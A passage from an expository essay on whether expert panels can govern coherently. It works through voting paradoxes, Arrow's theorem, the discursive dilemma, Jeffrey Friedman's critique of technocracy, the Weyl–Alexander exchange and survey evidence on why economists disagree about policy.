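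The example is persuasive because everyone in the shop wants the customer to breathe, whereas the nurse and the economist want different laws. Brennan's principle wouldn't take the vote from either of them unless somebody ruled that one of their views was morally unreasonable. It would exclude people who don't know what a minimum wage does, which might well improve the decision, but it wouldn't hand the decision to economists. Among the remaining voters, some well-informed people would want at least ten raises for each lost job and others at least a hundred, and the voters would still need a way to settle that disagreement.

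## The reply that experts who disagree can decide by vote

Experts who disagree about jobs and wages can settle the matter by voting, just as voters can. Appeal court judges vote when they disagree, and nobody calls the court incoherent for that. A defender of expert rule can therefore amend step 1 of the incoherence argument to say that technocracy gives decisions to a body of experts who follow a fixed rule when they disagree. Economists could then give the government a decision even if they had no single answer to a priority question.

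The Bank of England sets interest rates this way. In August 2025, four of the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee wanted to keep the rate at 4.25 per cent, four wanted to cut it to 4 per cent, and one, Alan Taylor, wanted to cut it to 3.75 per cent. According to the Bank's *Monetary Policy Summary and minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee meeting* (2025), the chair then held a second vote between only 4 and 4.25. Taylor voted for 4, and the cut passed by five to four. Business Day's *Bank of England cuts rate to 4% in 5-4 vote* (2025) reports that the committee had never needed two votes before.

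### When a majority is likely to be right

The committee members disagreed mainly about how persistent inflation would be, and there is a good argument for voting on such questions. The French philosopher Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member. If each forecaster is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of nine is right about 73 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. The American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule wants government agencies to make more use of expert votes. In *The Parliament of the Experts* (2009), he argues that a panel's vote will on average be more reliable than the judgement of the official in charge, but he limits the claim to questions of fact, causation and prediction.

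Condorcet's result gives much less support to a vote on how many raises justify a lost job. There may be no correct number for a majority to find. Even if there is one, nobody knows whether economists are right about it more than half the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of nine is right about 27 per cent of the time, and a larger panel is right even less often. Economists with the same training may also share a bias, in which case their errors aren't independent.

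Majority voting has another defence, which doesn't assume that there is a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the mathematician Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, for choices between two options, majority rule is the only rule that works for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one person's change of mind break a tie. A panel can therefore defend its procedure as fair without claiming that its majority is wise. But the theorem doesn't cover choices among more than two options, which governments often face.

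### A panel that goes round in circles

Suppose a government can afford only one of three programmes. New roads would do most for growth, cheap housing would do most for equality, and restoring wetlands would do most for the environment. Three economists, Rose, Hugh and Wendy, agree about what each programme would achieve but not about which goal matters most. Rose puts growth first, then equality, then the environment. Hugh's order is equality, environment, growth, and Wendy's is environment, growth, equality. Each economist ranks the programmes in the same order as the corresponding goals.

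| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Roads | Housing | Wetlands |
| Hugh | Housing | Wetlands | Roads |
| Wendy | Wetlands | Roads | Housing |

Rose and Wendy prefer roads to housing, and Rose and Hugh prefer housing to wetlands. A person with both preferences would normally prefer roads to wetlands, but Hugh and Wendy prefer wetlands to roads. The panel's majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each economist's ranking is consistent.

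The chair could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining programme in the second. If she starts with roads against housing, roads win and then lose to wetlands. If she starts with housing against wetlands, housing wins and then loses to roads. If she starts with wetlands against roads, wetlands win and then lose to housing. So the chair can get any programme she likes without knowing any economics, just by choosing the order of the votes.

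Cycles like this are not very common. If each of three economists were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three programmes, one panel in eighteen would have a cycle. Knowledge (XXG)'s *Social choice theory*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, cites a review of 265 real elections that found 25 cycles. It adds that cycles seem to occur more often in small bodies such as parliaments than in large electorates.

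### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's cycle might be a fault of majority voting that a better procedure would avoid. The American economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that no procedure based on rankings can avoid every such fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions on a procedure for turning the members' rankings into a ranking for the group:

1. It works whatever consistent rankings the members have.
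2. It always produces a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If every member prefers one option to another, the group does too.
4. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how members rank those two.
5. No member is a dictator, someone whose preferences the group always adopts whatever everyone else thinks.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options and two members, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting meets all but the second.

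The Borda count meets every condition except the fourth. With three options, each member gives three points to her first choice, two to her second and one to her third. On the panel of economists, each programme gets six points, so all three tie. A member can also help her favourite by dishonestly ranking its closest rival last. Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, reportedly answered this objection by saying that his scheme was for honest people.

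For expert panels, Arrow's theorem means that no voting procedure can guarantee a consistent ranking of the options without breaking one of the other conditions. A panel may therefore have no collective view of roads, housing and wetlands, even though every member has a view. The theorem doesn't imply that most panels will get stuck, and a stuck panel could still choose by drawing lots. The theorem also applies equally to parliaments and electorates. The political scientist William Riker took it to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent. A critic who uses the theorem against technocracy therefore has to explain why it does less damage to democracy.

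Some economists doubt that a group needs a consistent ranking. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow was expecting groups to reason like individuals. Arrow later replied that with a consistent ranking, the result doesn't depend on the path a group takes to it. His reply is especially strong against technocracy, because a parliament can defend a choice that depends on the order of the votes by appealing to its members' right to choose, but experts can't claim that their knowledge produced such a choice.

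### Options on a single line

The Scottish economist Duncan Black found the best-known exception in 1948, which gives up Arrow's first condition. Suppose the options lie on a line, and each member has one favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. With an odd number of members, the median member's favourite beats every other option.

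For example, five economists might think that one lost job is acceptable in exchange for at least 10, 20, 30, 60 and 100 raises respectively. The median, 30, beats 20 with the votes of the economists who want 30, 60 and 100, and it beats 60 with the votes of those who want 10, 20 and 30. The median is also hard to manipulate. If the economist who wants 100 asks for 1,000, the median is still 30, but the average rises from 44 to 224. The Bank of England's committee also ended up at its median, 4 per cent, which was the fifth of its nine preferred rates in order. A panel could choose a discount rate in the same way.

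Even so, somebody has to decide to use the median. Black (1991), in *Arrow's Work and the Normative Theory of Committees*, held that there are several kinds of average and therefore several acceptable procedures for a committee. If a wage rise would bring 40 raises for each lost job, the five economists would approve it if they used their median of 30 but reject it if they used their mean of 44.

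Rose, Hugh and Wendy can't use Black's result, because no ordering of their three programmes along a line makes everyone's preferences single-peaked. If there were such an ordering, nobody would put the middle programme last. But Rose puts wetlands last, Hugh puts roads last and Wendy puts housing last, so none of the three can be in the middle. Morreau (2014) leaves this proof as an exercise in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

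Discussion sometimes prevents a majority cycle. If the three economists all came to see their dispute as one of growth against the environment, with housing as the compromise, no cycle could occur, even if they still disagreed about which programme was best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which people gave their preferences before and after a discussion, and the results fit this idea. But some choices have several dimensions, and discussion cannot reduce them to one.

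Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, show that when choices have several dimensions, under certain conditions no rival can get 64 per cent of the vote against the option that the average voter likes best. A government could therefore require a 64 per cent majority for any change. This wouldn't break the economists' cycle, because every majority in it is two out of three, or about 67 per cent. It would also favour the existing policy, which may have nothing else to recommend it.

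### Scores instead of rankings

The rankings leave out how strongly each economist prefers one programme to another. To include this, the panel could agree on a score from 0 to 10 for how well each programme serves each goal, and let each member weight the goals. Rose, Hugh and Wendy each give 60 per cent of the weight to their first goal, 30 per cent to their second and 10 per cent to their third. The table also includes a regional airport, and its last three columns give the weighted scores.

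| Programme | Growth | Equality | Environment | Rose | Hugh | Wendy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Housing | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Wetlands | 3 | 2 | 9 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| Airport | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

If the panel adds up the weighted scores, the cycle disappears and housing wins with 15, ahead of wetlands with 14, roads with 13 and the airport with 11. But adding the scores assumes that a point from Wendy means the same as a point from Rose. If Wendy said she felt twice as strongly as the others, and the panel doubled her scores, wetlands would win by 20.5 to 18.8. Amartya Sen showed that measuring how strongly people prefer things doesn't avoid Arrow's problem unless those strengths can be compared between people. Robbins thought economists could not make such comparisons scientifically.

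A panel might decide that its members' scores count equally. That would be fair to the members, but in this case it would give growth, equality and the environment a third of the weight each, which none of the economists thinks is right.

Members could instead give each programme a grade, such as "good" or "poor", and the panel could rank programmes by their median grade. Arrow later acknowledged that his theorem doesn't cover grades. This method works only if the grades mean the same thing to every member. Three economists can probably agree on what counts as a good road, but they would have to settle the priority question before they could agree on when a road is as good as a wetland.

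### Sen's partial ranking

Sen has long argued that a ranking can be useful even if it leaves some options unranked. On his approach, one option ranks above another only if every admissible weighting of the goals puts it higher. If the admissible weightings are those of the three economists, housing ranks above the airport, because it scores higher under all three. It also scores higher under any average of their weights. Because the airport does slightly more for growth, the panel could not have ruled it out just by finding a programme that was at least as good on every goal.

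The government learns from this that it shouldn't build the airport, which could save it a lot of money. But the method ranks only one of the six pairs among the four programmes, housing against the airport. Somebody still has to choose among roads, housing and wetlands, the three programmes in the cycle, and the economists' shared judgement doesn't favour any of them.

Someone also has to decide which weightings to allow. If a fourth economist joins the panel and weights growth at 90 per cent and equality at 10 per cent, she will score the airport at 4.9 and housing at 4.4. The panel will then be unable to rank any two options unanimously. It could exclude her weights as unreasonable, but it would need an argument for that, and it may not be able to fault her knowledge of airports.

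### When the reasons don't support the decision

Governments usually want reasons from an expert panel as well as a decision, and voting can produce reasons that contradict the decision. Suppose Rose, Hugh and Wendy advise on whether to raise the minimum wage. They agree that the government should raise it if and only if doing so would eliminate no more than 20,000 jobs and higher pay for a million workers would justify losing that many.

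| | No more than 20,000 jobs lost? | Would a million raises justify that? | Go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugh | Yes | No | No |
| Wendy | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each economist is consistent, but the panel accepts both reasons for the rise and rejects the rise itself. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Their paper *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) gives a starker example, in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Separate majorities think that the danger is serious, that the device will work and that they can afford it. Yet all three employees vote against buying it, because each rejects a different claim.

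List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule won't remove the problem in general, because no procedure can accept every consistent set of individual judgements, treat all members alike, decide each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and always give consistent results. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, found an exception much like Black's. Majority voting gives consistent answers if the members can stand in a single line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. Rose, Hugh and Wendy can't do this. The first two questions require Rose to stand between Hugh and Wendy, but on the third she alone says yes, which leaves a no on each side of her.

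A panel can vote only on the reasons and accept what follows from them, in which case the rise goes ahead, or it can vote only on the conclusion and reject the rise without giving collective reasons. Courts face the same choice. A government could also go back to separating goals from means, so that parliament answers the second question and the economists vote only on the first. The economists' report would then be consistent, but they would no longer decide how much a lost job matters.

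### Who sits on the panel

A defender of expert rule could accept all this and point out that panels with awkward disagreements still reach decisions. Arrow's theorem and the discursive dilemma are problems for any group that votes. A difficulty more specific to technocracy is that the result depends on who gets to vote. If one of the Bank of England members who wanted 4 per cent had preferred 4.25, the rate would not have changed.

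A government can check forecasters' records, but it has no such test for priorities. The median member of the panel of five wanted 30 raises for each lost job, so a wage rise that brought 50 would pass. If the economist who wants 10 retires and one who wants 80 replaces her, the median becomes 60 and the same wage rise fails, even though the two economists might know the same things about employment. A single appointment could likewise change a panel's inequality aversion enough to switch its choice between policies G and W.

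May's theorem doesn't help here, because it requires a rule to treat all voters alike but takes the list of voters as given. The comparison with courts doesn't help either. A judge's vote counts because the law gives it to whoever holds the office, and judges don't need to claim better values than other people. That is why politicians fight so hard over appointments to the United States Supreme Court. A legislature could give a panel of economists the same kind of authority, but their knowledge still wouldn't explain why the weights they give to competing values should count more than a bus driver's.

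The best answer is to choose a panel whose values match the public's. If a fifth of the public wants at least a hundred raises for each lost job, a fifth of the economists on the panel should want that too. The panel could then do better than a referendum, because people's answers often depend on factual mistakes. A voter might ask for a hundred raises because she thinks that people who lose their jobs never find another. An economist who cares just as much about unemployment, but knows how long it usually lasts, might ask for only forty. The panel's vote would be close to what the public would want if it knew what economists know.

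To set up such a panel, the government would have to measure people's values separately from their beliefs, and then find economists who share those values. This may be feasible for a single number, but five goals can be ranked in 120 ways, too many for an ordinary committee to represent. Members who match the public on everything in the survey could still differ from it in some other way, as Estlund warned about educated voters. And if the public's preferences form a cycle, a panel that represents them accurately will have the same cycle.

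Anyone who wants the panel to mirror the public's values also concedes that economists' own values have no special authority. The members' knowledge would entitle them to judge what a policy will do, but the weights they give its effects would count only because the public shares them. If the public came to care more about lost jobs, the government would have to replace some of the economists, even if they were as good at economics as ever.

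## The view that experts fail for lack of facts, not for lack of agreed values

Experts who share the same priorities can still give opposite advice if they disagree about the facts. For example, two economists might advise a parliament that has decided to accept at most one lost job for every thirty raises. Both think that a higher minimum wage would give a million workers a raise. One expects it to eliminate 20,000 jobs, or one for every fifty raises, so she recommends it. The other expects it to eliminate 50,000, or one for every twenty raises, so he advises against it.

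The American political theorist Jeffrey Friedman thought disagreement about facts was the main trouble with expert rule. In *Power Without Knowledge* (2019), he grants for the sake of argument that governments ought to relieve suffering, and asks whether anyone knows enough to do it. Gunn (2020), in *Political Epistemology Beyond Democratic Theory*, calls this an "internal" criticism, because Friedman judges technocracy by its own aim. Experts could fail this test even if everyone shared the same goals.

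### Four kinds of knowledge

Kevin Corcoran, who reviewed the book in a series of posts for the economics website Econlib, quotes Friedman's list of what a government needs to know:

1. Which social problems are real, and how many people they affect and how badly.
2. What causes those problems.
3. What would solve, reduce or prevent them.
4. What the solutions would cost, including costs that nobody intended.

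To address low pay, the government would need to know how many workers can't live on their wages. It would need to know whether they earn little because employers face no competition for staff or because the workers lack skills, and whether a higher minimum wage would raise their incomes. It would also need to know the higher wage's other effects, including those on jobs and prices and any that nobody has thought of. A mistake about any of these could ruin the policy. Officials pass Friedman's test if they get these things right often enough to do more good than harm overall.

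The list depends on values more than it appears to. Whether a policy's costs exceed its benefits is partly a question of priorities, and so is whether a mild problem that affects many people is more serious than a severe one that affects few. Friedman can set both questions aside because he has granted the technocrat's goals.

### Why people are hard to predict

Most policies work by changing what people do, so officials have to predict how people will respond. Friedman's argument against such predictions, quoted in another Econlib post, is that people who act deliberately do what seems best to them in the circumstances as they see them, and what seems best depends on all the other ideas they hold. Those ideas differ from person to person, and officials can't see them.

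Friedman imagines a girl who reads *The Communist Manifesto* at fourteen and Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, a defence of capitalism, at eighteen. Another girl reads the two in the opposite order. By twenty-two they have read the same books, but each read the later ones in light of the earlier ones, so they may understand society very differently. An official with a complete list of their reading would still not know what either of them thinks.

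Economists usually try to avoid this problem by predicting behaviour from incentives. Friedman objects, in passages that Econlib quotes, that an incentive affects only people who notice it, and that its effect depends on how they interpret it. When the minimum wage goes up, one café owner might dismiss a waiter, another might raise her prices, and a third might keep all his staff because he expects better-paid customers to buy more coffee. An economist can calculate what the new wage will cost each owner without knowing how any of them will respond. Friedman thinks that behavioural economists, who study the mistakes people make, predict behaviour no better, because they assume that everyone makes the same mistakes.

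A government needs to predict only the total number of lost jobs, not each café owner's decision, and with enough cafés the unusual decisions might cancel out. Friedman replies that nobody can treat unusual ideas as random noise, because each has its own history and logic. He is right that the decisions needn't cancel out, but statistics can still be useful. A motor insurer can forecast next year's claims fairly well without knowing which drivers will crash, because the mix of drivers changes slowly.

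Statistical forecasts are least reliable when a policy changes how people think. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019), the economist Glen Weyl gives the example of the Phillips curve, a past relationship between inflation and unemployment that governments used to steer the economy in the mid-twentieth century. The relationship broke down in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment were both high. Robert Lucas and other economists argued that planners had underestimated how well businesses would anticipate and adjust to the policy.

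Friedman accepts that people also share many ideas, because they go to similar schools, follow the same news and obey the same social norms. He wants researchers to find out, case by case, where people think alike enough for a forecast to be reliable. He calls officials who would do this "judicious" and thinks very few experts do it now.

### When the answer looks obvious

Friedman uses the term "naive realism" for the belief that the truth about a social problem is plain and needs no interpretation. In an example from Econlib, someone sees a gap between two groups, says that past prejudice obviously caused it, and concludes that a particular programme will close it. This person may be right, but other people dispute both the explanation and the remedy.

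Friedman thinks disagreement among experts is evidence against naive realism. If the effects of a law were plain, people who had studied it for years would presumably agree about them. A naive realist can answer that the disagreement is fake, perhaps because companies pay economists to deny what everyone can see. Friedman replies that policies can backfire in ways nobody expected, so an honest expert may doubt a policy that looks plainly good. In an earlier essay, *From Political Ignorance to Political Polarization* (2017), Friedman adds that when experts disagree, at least one side must lack the knowledge it needs, and that even when they agree, they may all be wrong.

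One of the two economists may have an excellent forecast and the other may simply have made a mistake, so their disagreement doesn't show that nobody knows the answer. In Econlib's critical post on the book, Corcoran also complains that Friedman counts something as self-evident only if all rational observers accept it. By that standard, the principle that a statement and its denial can't both be true might not be self-evident, because the philosopher Graham Priest disputes it. Friedman's better point is that outsiders usually can't tell which expert is right. The Kaiser faced this problem in 1917, when his chancellor and his admirals disagreed about submarine warfare.

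Naive realism can also turn a dispute about facts into a quarrel about morals, as Econlib explains. Someone who thinks it is obvious that a higher minimum wage helps the poor may conclude that anyone who opposes it doesn't care about the poor. But an opponent may care just as much and expect the higher wage to put poor people out of work.

Friedman counts ordinary voters as technocrats too. He defines technocracy as government that aims to solve, reduce or prevent its people's social and economic problems, whoever does the work. A voter who turns against a government because of inflation is claiming, at least tacitly, to know whether its policies worked. Friedman calls such voters "citizen-technocrats". He thinks they often assume problems are simple and look for a strong leader with good intentions.

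Experts are more aware than voters that policies can backfire, but the more an expert has read, the more support she can find for what she already believes and the more easily she can dismiss everything else. Friedman calls this the "spiral of conviction". He doesn't know whether confident experts or uninformed voters do more damage. According to Gunn, he also declines to say whether present governments do more harm than good, since nobody can foresee how large their mistakes will be. He therefore can't say whether those governments pass his own test.

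### Moore's objection and Friedman's alternative

Alfred Moore thinks Friedman stretches the word "technocracy" too far. If it covers every voter who wants the government to solve a problem, then criticizing technocracy means criticizing nearly all modern democratic politics. Moore writes in his essay's abstract that this broad usage comes at the expense of "effacing other dimensions of democratic politics". He is especially concerned about pluralism, in which competing parties share power and nobody's solution goes unchallenged. Friedman calls Donald Trump the "technocrat-in-chief" because Trump offers simple solutions and promises to push them through. Moore answers that populists and technocrats both dislike party competition but are still different, and that each gains strength by reacting to the other's excesses.

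Friedman proposes giving people more chances to leave what doesn't suit them, so that fewer decisions have to suit everybody. A person can tell that his own shoes pinch much more easily than he can choose shoes for the whole country. In an "exitocracy", as Friedman calls it, dissatisfied workers and customers could go to a competitor, and the government would redistribute wealth so that poor people could afford to leave too.

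In an exitocracy, somebody would still have to decide which problems to leave to individuals. Moore gives the example of a homeowner who builds a wall to keep out floodwater, which may then end up next door. The government has to predict where the water will go and decide whether the neighbours should have to put up with it. It would also have to choose a level of taxation, and Corcoran points out that this takes the knowledge Friedman says officials lack. Friedman admits that an exitocracy would rely on such predictions, and claims only that it would need fewer of them.

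### Policies that work without a theory of behaviour

Other critics doubt that people are as unpredictable as Friedman suggests. Gunn reports that Robert Reamer thinks a shared language makes people more alike, and that Oscar Larsson thinks social structures do. Both believe that officials already use this similarity to make reliable predictions. Zeynep Pamuk wants evidence of how much trouble people's differing ideas cause.

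Pamuk's request seems the right one, because policies vary enormously in how much they depend on what people think. Chlorine in the water supply kills germs whatever customers believe about it. The government still has to make the water company add it, which Friedman would say means predicting behaviour. But it is much easier to predict whether a few companies will follow a rule that inspectors enforce than how a million employers will respond to a new wage.

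A government can also learn that a policy works without learning why. It could try the policy in some towns, compare them with similar towns without it, and extend it if the results are good. This is safer than relying on a theory, but Weyl warns that some development projects succeeded in small trials and then failed on a larger scale. Friedman's doubts therefore apply most strongly to large, new policies whose results depend on millions of people's decisions.

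### Weyl and Alexander on formal methods

Weyl has a narrower target than Friedman. He uses "technocracy" to mean the view that governments should leave most policy to experts trained in formal methods, such as economic theory and statistics, while the public judges only the final results. He first objects that formal methods leave out much of what the public knows. Every model has to simplify, and experts are likely to miss problems that don't affect people like themselves. According to Weyl, American regulators before the 2008 financial crisis moved in the same circles as financiers and had little contact with the borrowers who were getting into trouble.

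The public can correct such mistakes only through the channels that experts provide, such as votes, surveys and bets. Under Robin Hanson's futarchy, for instance, a farmer who saw that a crop subsidy would fail could affect the decision only by betting against it. Weyl points out that experts communicate with one another by writing papers and arguing in seminars instead, which suggests that they know how much a vote or a price leaves out.

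Weyl's second complaint is that outsiders can't check designs they don't understand. Governments have sold radio frequencies through auctions so complicated that few people could spot the flaws. He says some of those who could, often friends of the designers, made money from the flaws. He would give up some performance on paper for what he calls "legibility", meaning that outsiders can understand a design well enough to criticise it. He wants artificial intelligence to be legible too, because a system built to pursue its designers' idea of the good could inherit their blind spots.

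Some of these blind spots concern values. A formula can assign children to schools fairly within one district while taking the district's boundaries and taxes as given. Weyl complains that this closes off arguments about segregation and funding, which may matter more to parents than the fairness of the formula.

Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that critics of technocracy keep citing the same few disasters, such as Soviet collective farms and Brasília, the planned capital of Brazil. He used the critics' hostile language to describe compulsory vaccination, school desegregation, the American interstate highways, measures against climate change and coronavirus lockdowns. In nineteenth-century England, rallies against smallpox vaccination drew tens of thousands of people, and officials continued the policy.

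Vaccination is Alexander's best example, because nearly everyone wanted less smallpox and the officials knew more about how to get it. The highways are a less clear example, because whether they were worth building depends partly on how much the people in their path count, which is a question of priorities. By Alexander's own account, the government moved some highways to places with less political influence when residents elsewhere resisted. Desegregation was also mainly a matter of justice, so its success is weak evidence about whether experts can forecast.

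Alexander also thinks that the word "technocracy" runs together five separate questions:

- Does a planner impose the system, or does it develop by itself?
- Does a fixed rule make the decisions, or does human judgement?
- Is the government autocratic or democratic?
- Does it follow expert opinion or popular opinion?
- Does it consult the people whom its decision will affect?

These distinctions weaken Weyl's argument from history. Robert Moses, who rebuilt much of New York, had no formal training in city planning, and nobody tested the design of Brasília against an alternative. Their failures are therefore poor evidence against statistics or controlled trials.

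Alexander is most interested in fixed rules, which he defends as a protection against bias. A college official who judges applicants individually can reject people because of their race without anybody noticing, but if the college uses a formula that gives too little weight to mathematics, everyone can see the mistake and object. Alexander also cites research in which a formula diagnosed psychosis better than doctors did. Doctors who used the formula to supplement their own judgement usually did worse than the formula alone.

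The formula's success shows that people can make good predictions without knowing what is going on in someone's mind. But an employer may change his hiring in response to a law, while a patient doesn't change her illness in response to the formula. Alexander isn't sure the result extends to wider social decisions. His point about inspection only partly answers Weyl, because most people can follow a simple admissions formula but not a spectrum auction.

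Responding in *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he had a limited and sometimes mistaken grasp of the rationalists, an online community that he had criticised and Alexander had defended. He described his essay as partly self-criticism, because he designs markets and voting systems for a living and doesn't oppose such mechanisms. But he held to his main charge, saying that decades of community activism lay behind desegregation and that Taiwan had done best against the coronavirus with a digital minister, Audrey Tang, who rejected the rationalists' approach. He also refused to treat fixed rules and top-down control as separate issues. He argued that people who call their method a "mechanism" are often claiming that it is uniquely unbiased and that they needn't justify it to anyone who reasons differently.

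### Why settled goals would not be enough

Friedman gives a second reason why experts disagree, apart from contested values. The table shows whether economists would support a wage rise that benefits a million workers, depending on how many raises they require for each job lost.

| Jobs lost | Raises per lost job | Demands 10 | Demands 30 | Demands 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
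| 20,000 | 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 50,000 | 20 | Yes | No | No |
| 200,000 | 5 | No | No | No |

Economists in the same row differ only in their values, and those in the same column differ only in their forecasts. Neither difference always changes whether they support the rise. All three economists support it if the forecast is 5,000 lost jobs, and someone who demands only ten raises will support it whether the forecast is 20,000 or 50,000.

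Friedman's criticism therefore applies to the weak form of technocracy, which the argument from contested values largely doesn't address. In this form, a parliament chooses the goal and leaves the means to experts, which works only if the experts know enough about the means. If they don't, the arrangement is unreliable but still coherent, since a government can have consistent goals and be bad at achieving them. Taking the forecast away from the economists wouldn't help by itself, because politicians and voters would need the same knowledge.

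It can be hard to tell whether people disagree about facts or about values. Friedman thinks moral disagreements are rarer than they seem, because people mistake disputes about facts for disputes about values. Friedman (2020), in *Political Epistemology, Technocracy, and Political Anthropology*, also describes how people present a policy as good in itself, so that they no longer have to ask whether it works. That happens, but someone who says it is wrong to pay anyone less than a certain wage, whatever the consequences, may mean it.

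Values can also affect forecasts. David Card and Alan Krueger's study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey cast doubt on the usual view that a higher minimum wage eliminates jobs. Friedman suspects that many economists accepted this finding too readily because it suited their politics. If he is right, two economists may forecast differently partly because their values differ, even if both sincerely believe they are arguing only about the facts.

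## Whether economists disagree about facts or about values

Jeffrey Friedman's suspicion that many moral disagreements are really factual ones has a famous precedent in economics. In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, the American economist Milton Friedman wrote that disinterested people in the West disagree about economic policy mostly because they predict different results. He thought better evidence could in principle settle such disagreements, but that differences over basic values were ones "about which men can ultimately only fight".

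His example was the minimum wage. He thought nearly everyone wants workers to earn a "living wage", but supporters of a legal minimum expect it to reduce poverty by raising low pay, while opponents expect it to increase poverty by putting people out of work. He expected most of the disagreement to disappear if the two sides agreed on how the law would affect poverty, though he allowed that some people might still object to its political or social effects.

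If he was right, the argument from contested values is much weaker. Economists might still disagree about how many raises justify a lost job, but the government would seldom need to settle that disagreement, because nearly all of their answers would lead to the same policy.

Milton Friedman claimed that disagreements about economic policy come more from different predictions than from different values. His example of the minimum wage supports this less well than he supposed. He admitted that "living wage" was ambiguous, and this matters. An economist who demands ten raises for each lost job and one who demands a hundred may both want everybody to earn a living wage. They disagree when some workers can earn one only if others lose their jobs, and their shared goal doesn't settle the disagreement. But perhaps few people differ that much in practice. Friedman said that his claim was itself a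 factual one, to be accepted or rejected on the evidence.

### Thirteen proposals and 134 economists

One way to test the claim is to ask economists what they predict, what they value and which policies they support, and then see whether their predictions or their values are the better guide to the policies. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1997) did this in *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* In the summer of 1996 they surveyed labour economists and public economists, who study taxes and government spending, at the universities with the 40 leading economics departments in the United States. Sixty-five labour economists and 69 public economists replied, response rates of 39 and 66 per cent.

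The two surveys listed thirteen proposals in total, and each economist rated the six or seven in their own survey by marking a line from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favor". The labour economists' proposals included raising the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.15 an hour, and the public economists' included replacing income taxes with a value added tax. The economists then estimated quantities relevant to the proposals, such as how much teenage employment changes when the minimum wage rises by 10 per cent.

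They also answered four questions about values by marking a line for each. They indicated whether the federal government should redistribute more or less income than it did, and what their answer would be if redistribution did no harm to efficiency. They then indicated whether policy should give more weight to equity or to efficiency, and to individual or to social responsibility. Finally, they named their political party.

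The economists disagreed about nearly every policy proposal. At least three quarters of them took the same side on only one, raising the petrol tax by 25 cents a gallon. On a typical proposal, their marks varied about as much as if they had been spread evenly along the line.

Their views on policy followed their values much more closely than their estimates.

| | Labour economists | Public economists |
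|---|---|---|
| Median correlation of policy views with values | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Median correlation of policy views with relevant estimates | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Proposals on which values had a significant effect | 6 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| Proposals on which estimates had a significant effect | 1 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

The correlations here run from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that goes with variation in the other. Among labour economists, answers to a typical values question therefore accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in views on a typical proposal, and a typical estimate accounted for about 4 per cent. The last two rows come from regressions, in which Fuchs and colleagues looked for the effect of each kind of answer while holding the others constant.

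Labour economists were more likely to support affirmative action if they estimated that discrimination by employers caused much of the pay gap between men and women. Public economists' estimates also mattered for their views on tax breaks for retirement saving and on who should pay for schools.

In Milton Friedman's own example, the minimum wage, economists' forecasts of job losses did not help predict whether they supported an increase once Fuchs and colleagues accounted for their values and party. The typical labour economist expected a 10 per cent increase to reduce teenage employment by 1 per cent, but the middle half of the answers spanned three percentage points, so differences in forecasts could have explained differences in support. When Fuchs and colleagues left out values and party, forecasts helped somewhat to predict support, but only after they dropped one extreme answer. They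 suggest that labour economists cared more about who gains from a minimum wage than about how many jobs it eliminates.

Friedman hoped that progress in economics would bring people closer to agreement, and it had done so on how much unions raise their members' pay. The economist H. Gregg Lewis spent many years working out why studies of this question had reached different results. By 1996, at least half the labour economists put the effect between 10 and 15 per cent. Yet they still disagreed about whether to make it easier to form a union, and their values were a good predictor of which side they took. They also disagreed about a factual question, whether unions make firms more productive. But once Fuchs and colleagues had taken values into account, the economists' estimates of both effects together did not significantly improve predictions of which side they took.

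Most questions had no one like Lewis, and on those the economists were too sure of their figures. For many of the survey's estimates, economists gave a range that they were 95 per cent certain contained the truth. If they had judged their uncertainty well, and the average estimate was about right, roughly one range in twenty should have missed that average. On the typical question, 41 per cent of the labour economists' ranges missed it, as did 34 per cent of the public economists'. Even the value that fell inside the most ranges was outside about a fifth of them. A minister who asked one of these economists for a forecast would probably have got a range that was too narrow.

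### Forecasts hidden in the values questions

These results count against Milton Friedman's view, but less than the table suggests. With about 65 replies, a survey can easily miss a modest effect of forecasts. All the questions together explained between a fifth and a half of the variation in labour economists' views, and typically about a fifth of the variation in public economists' views, so much of the disagreement had some other source. Part of it may have come from confusion over details. "Mandatory saving accounts" could mean many different schemes, and Fuchs and colleagues had the least success explaining opinions about that proposal.

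The estimates also covered only a few of the relevant facts. An economist might support a higher minimum wage because she expects workers to stay longer in better-paid jobs. The survey had no question about that, so her factual belief could be mistaken for a value.

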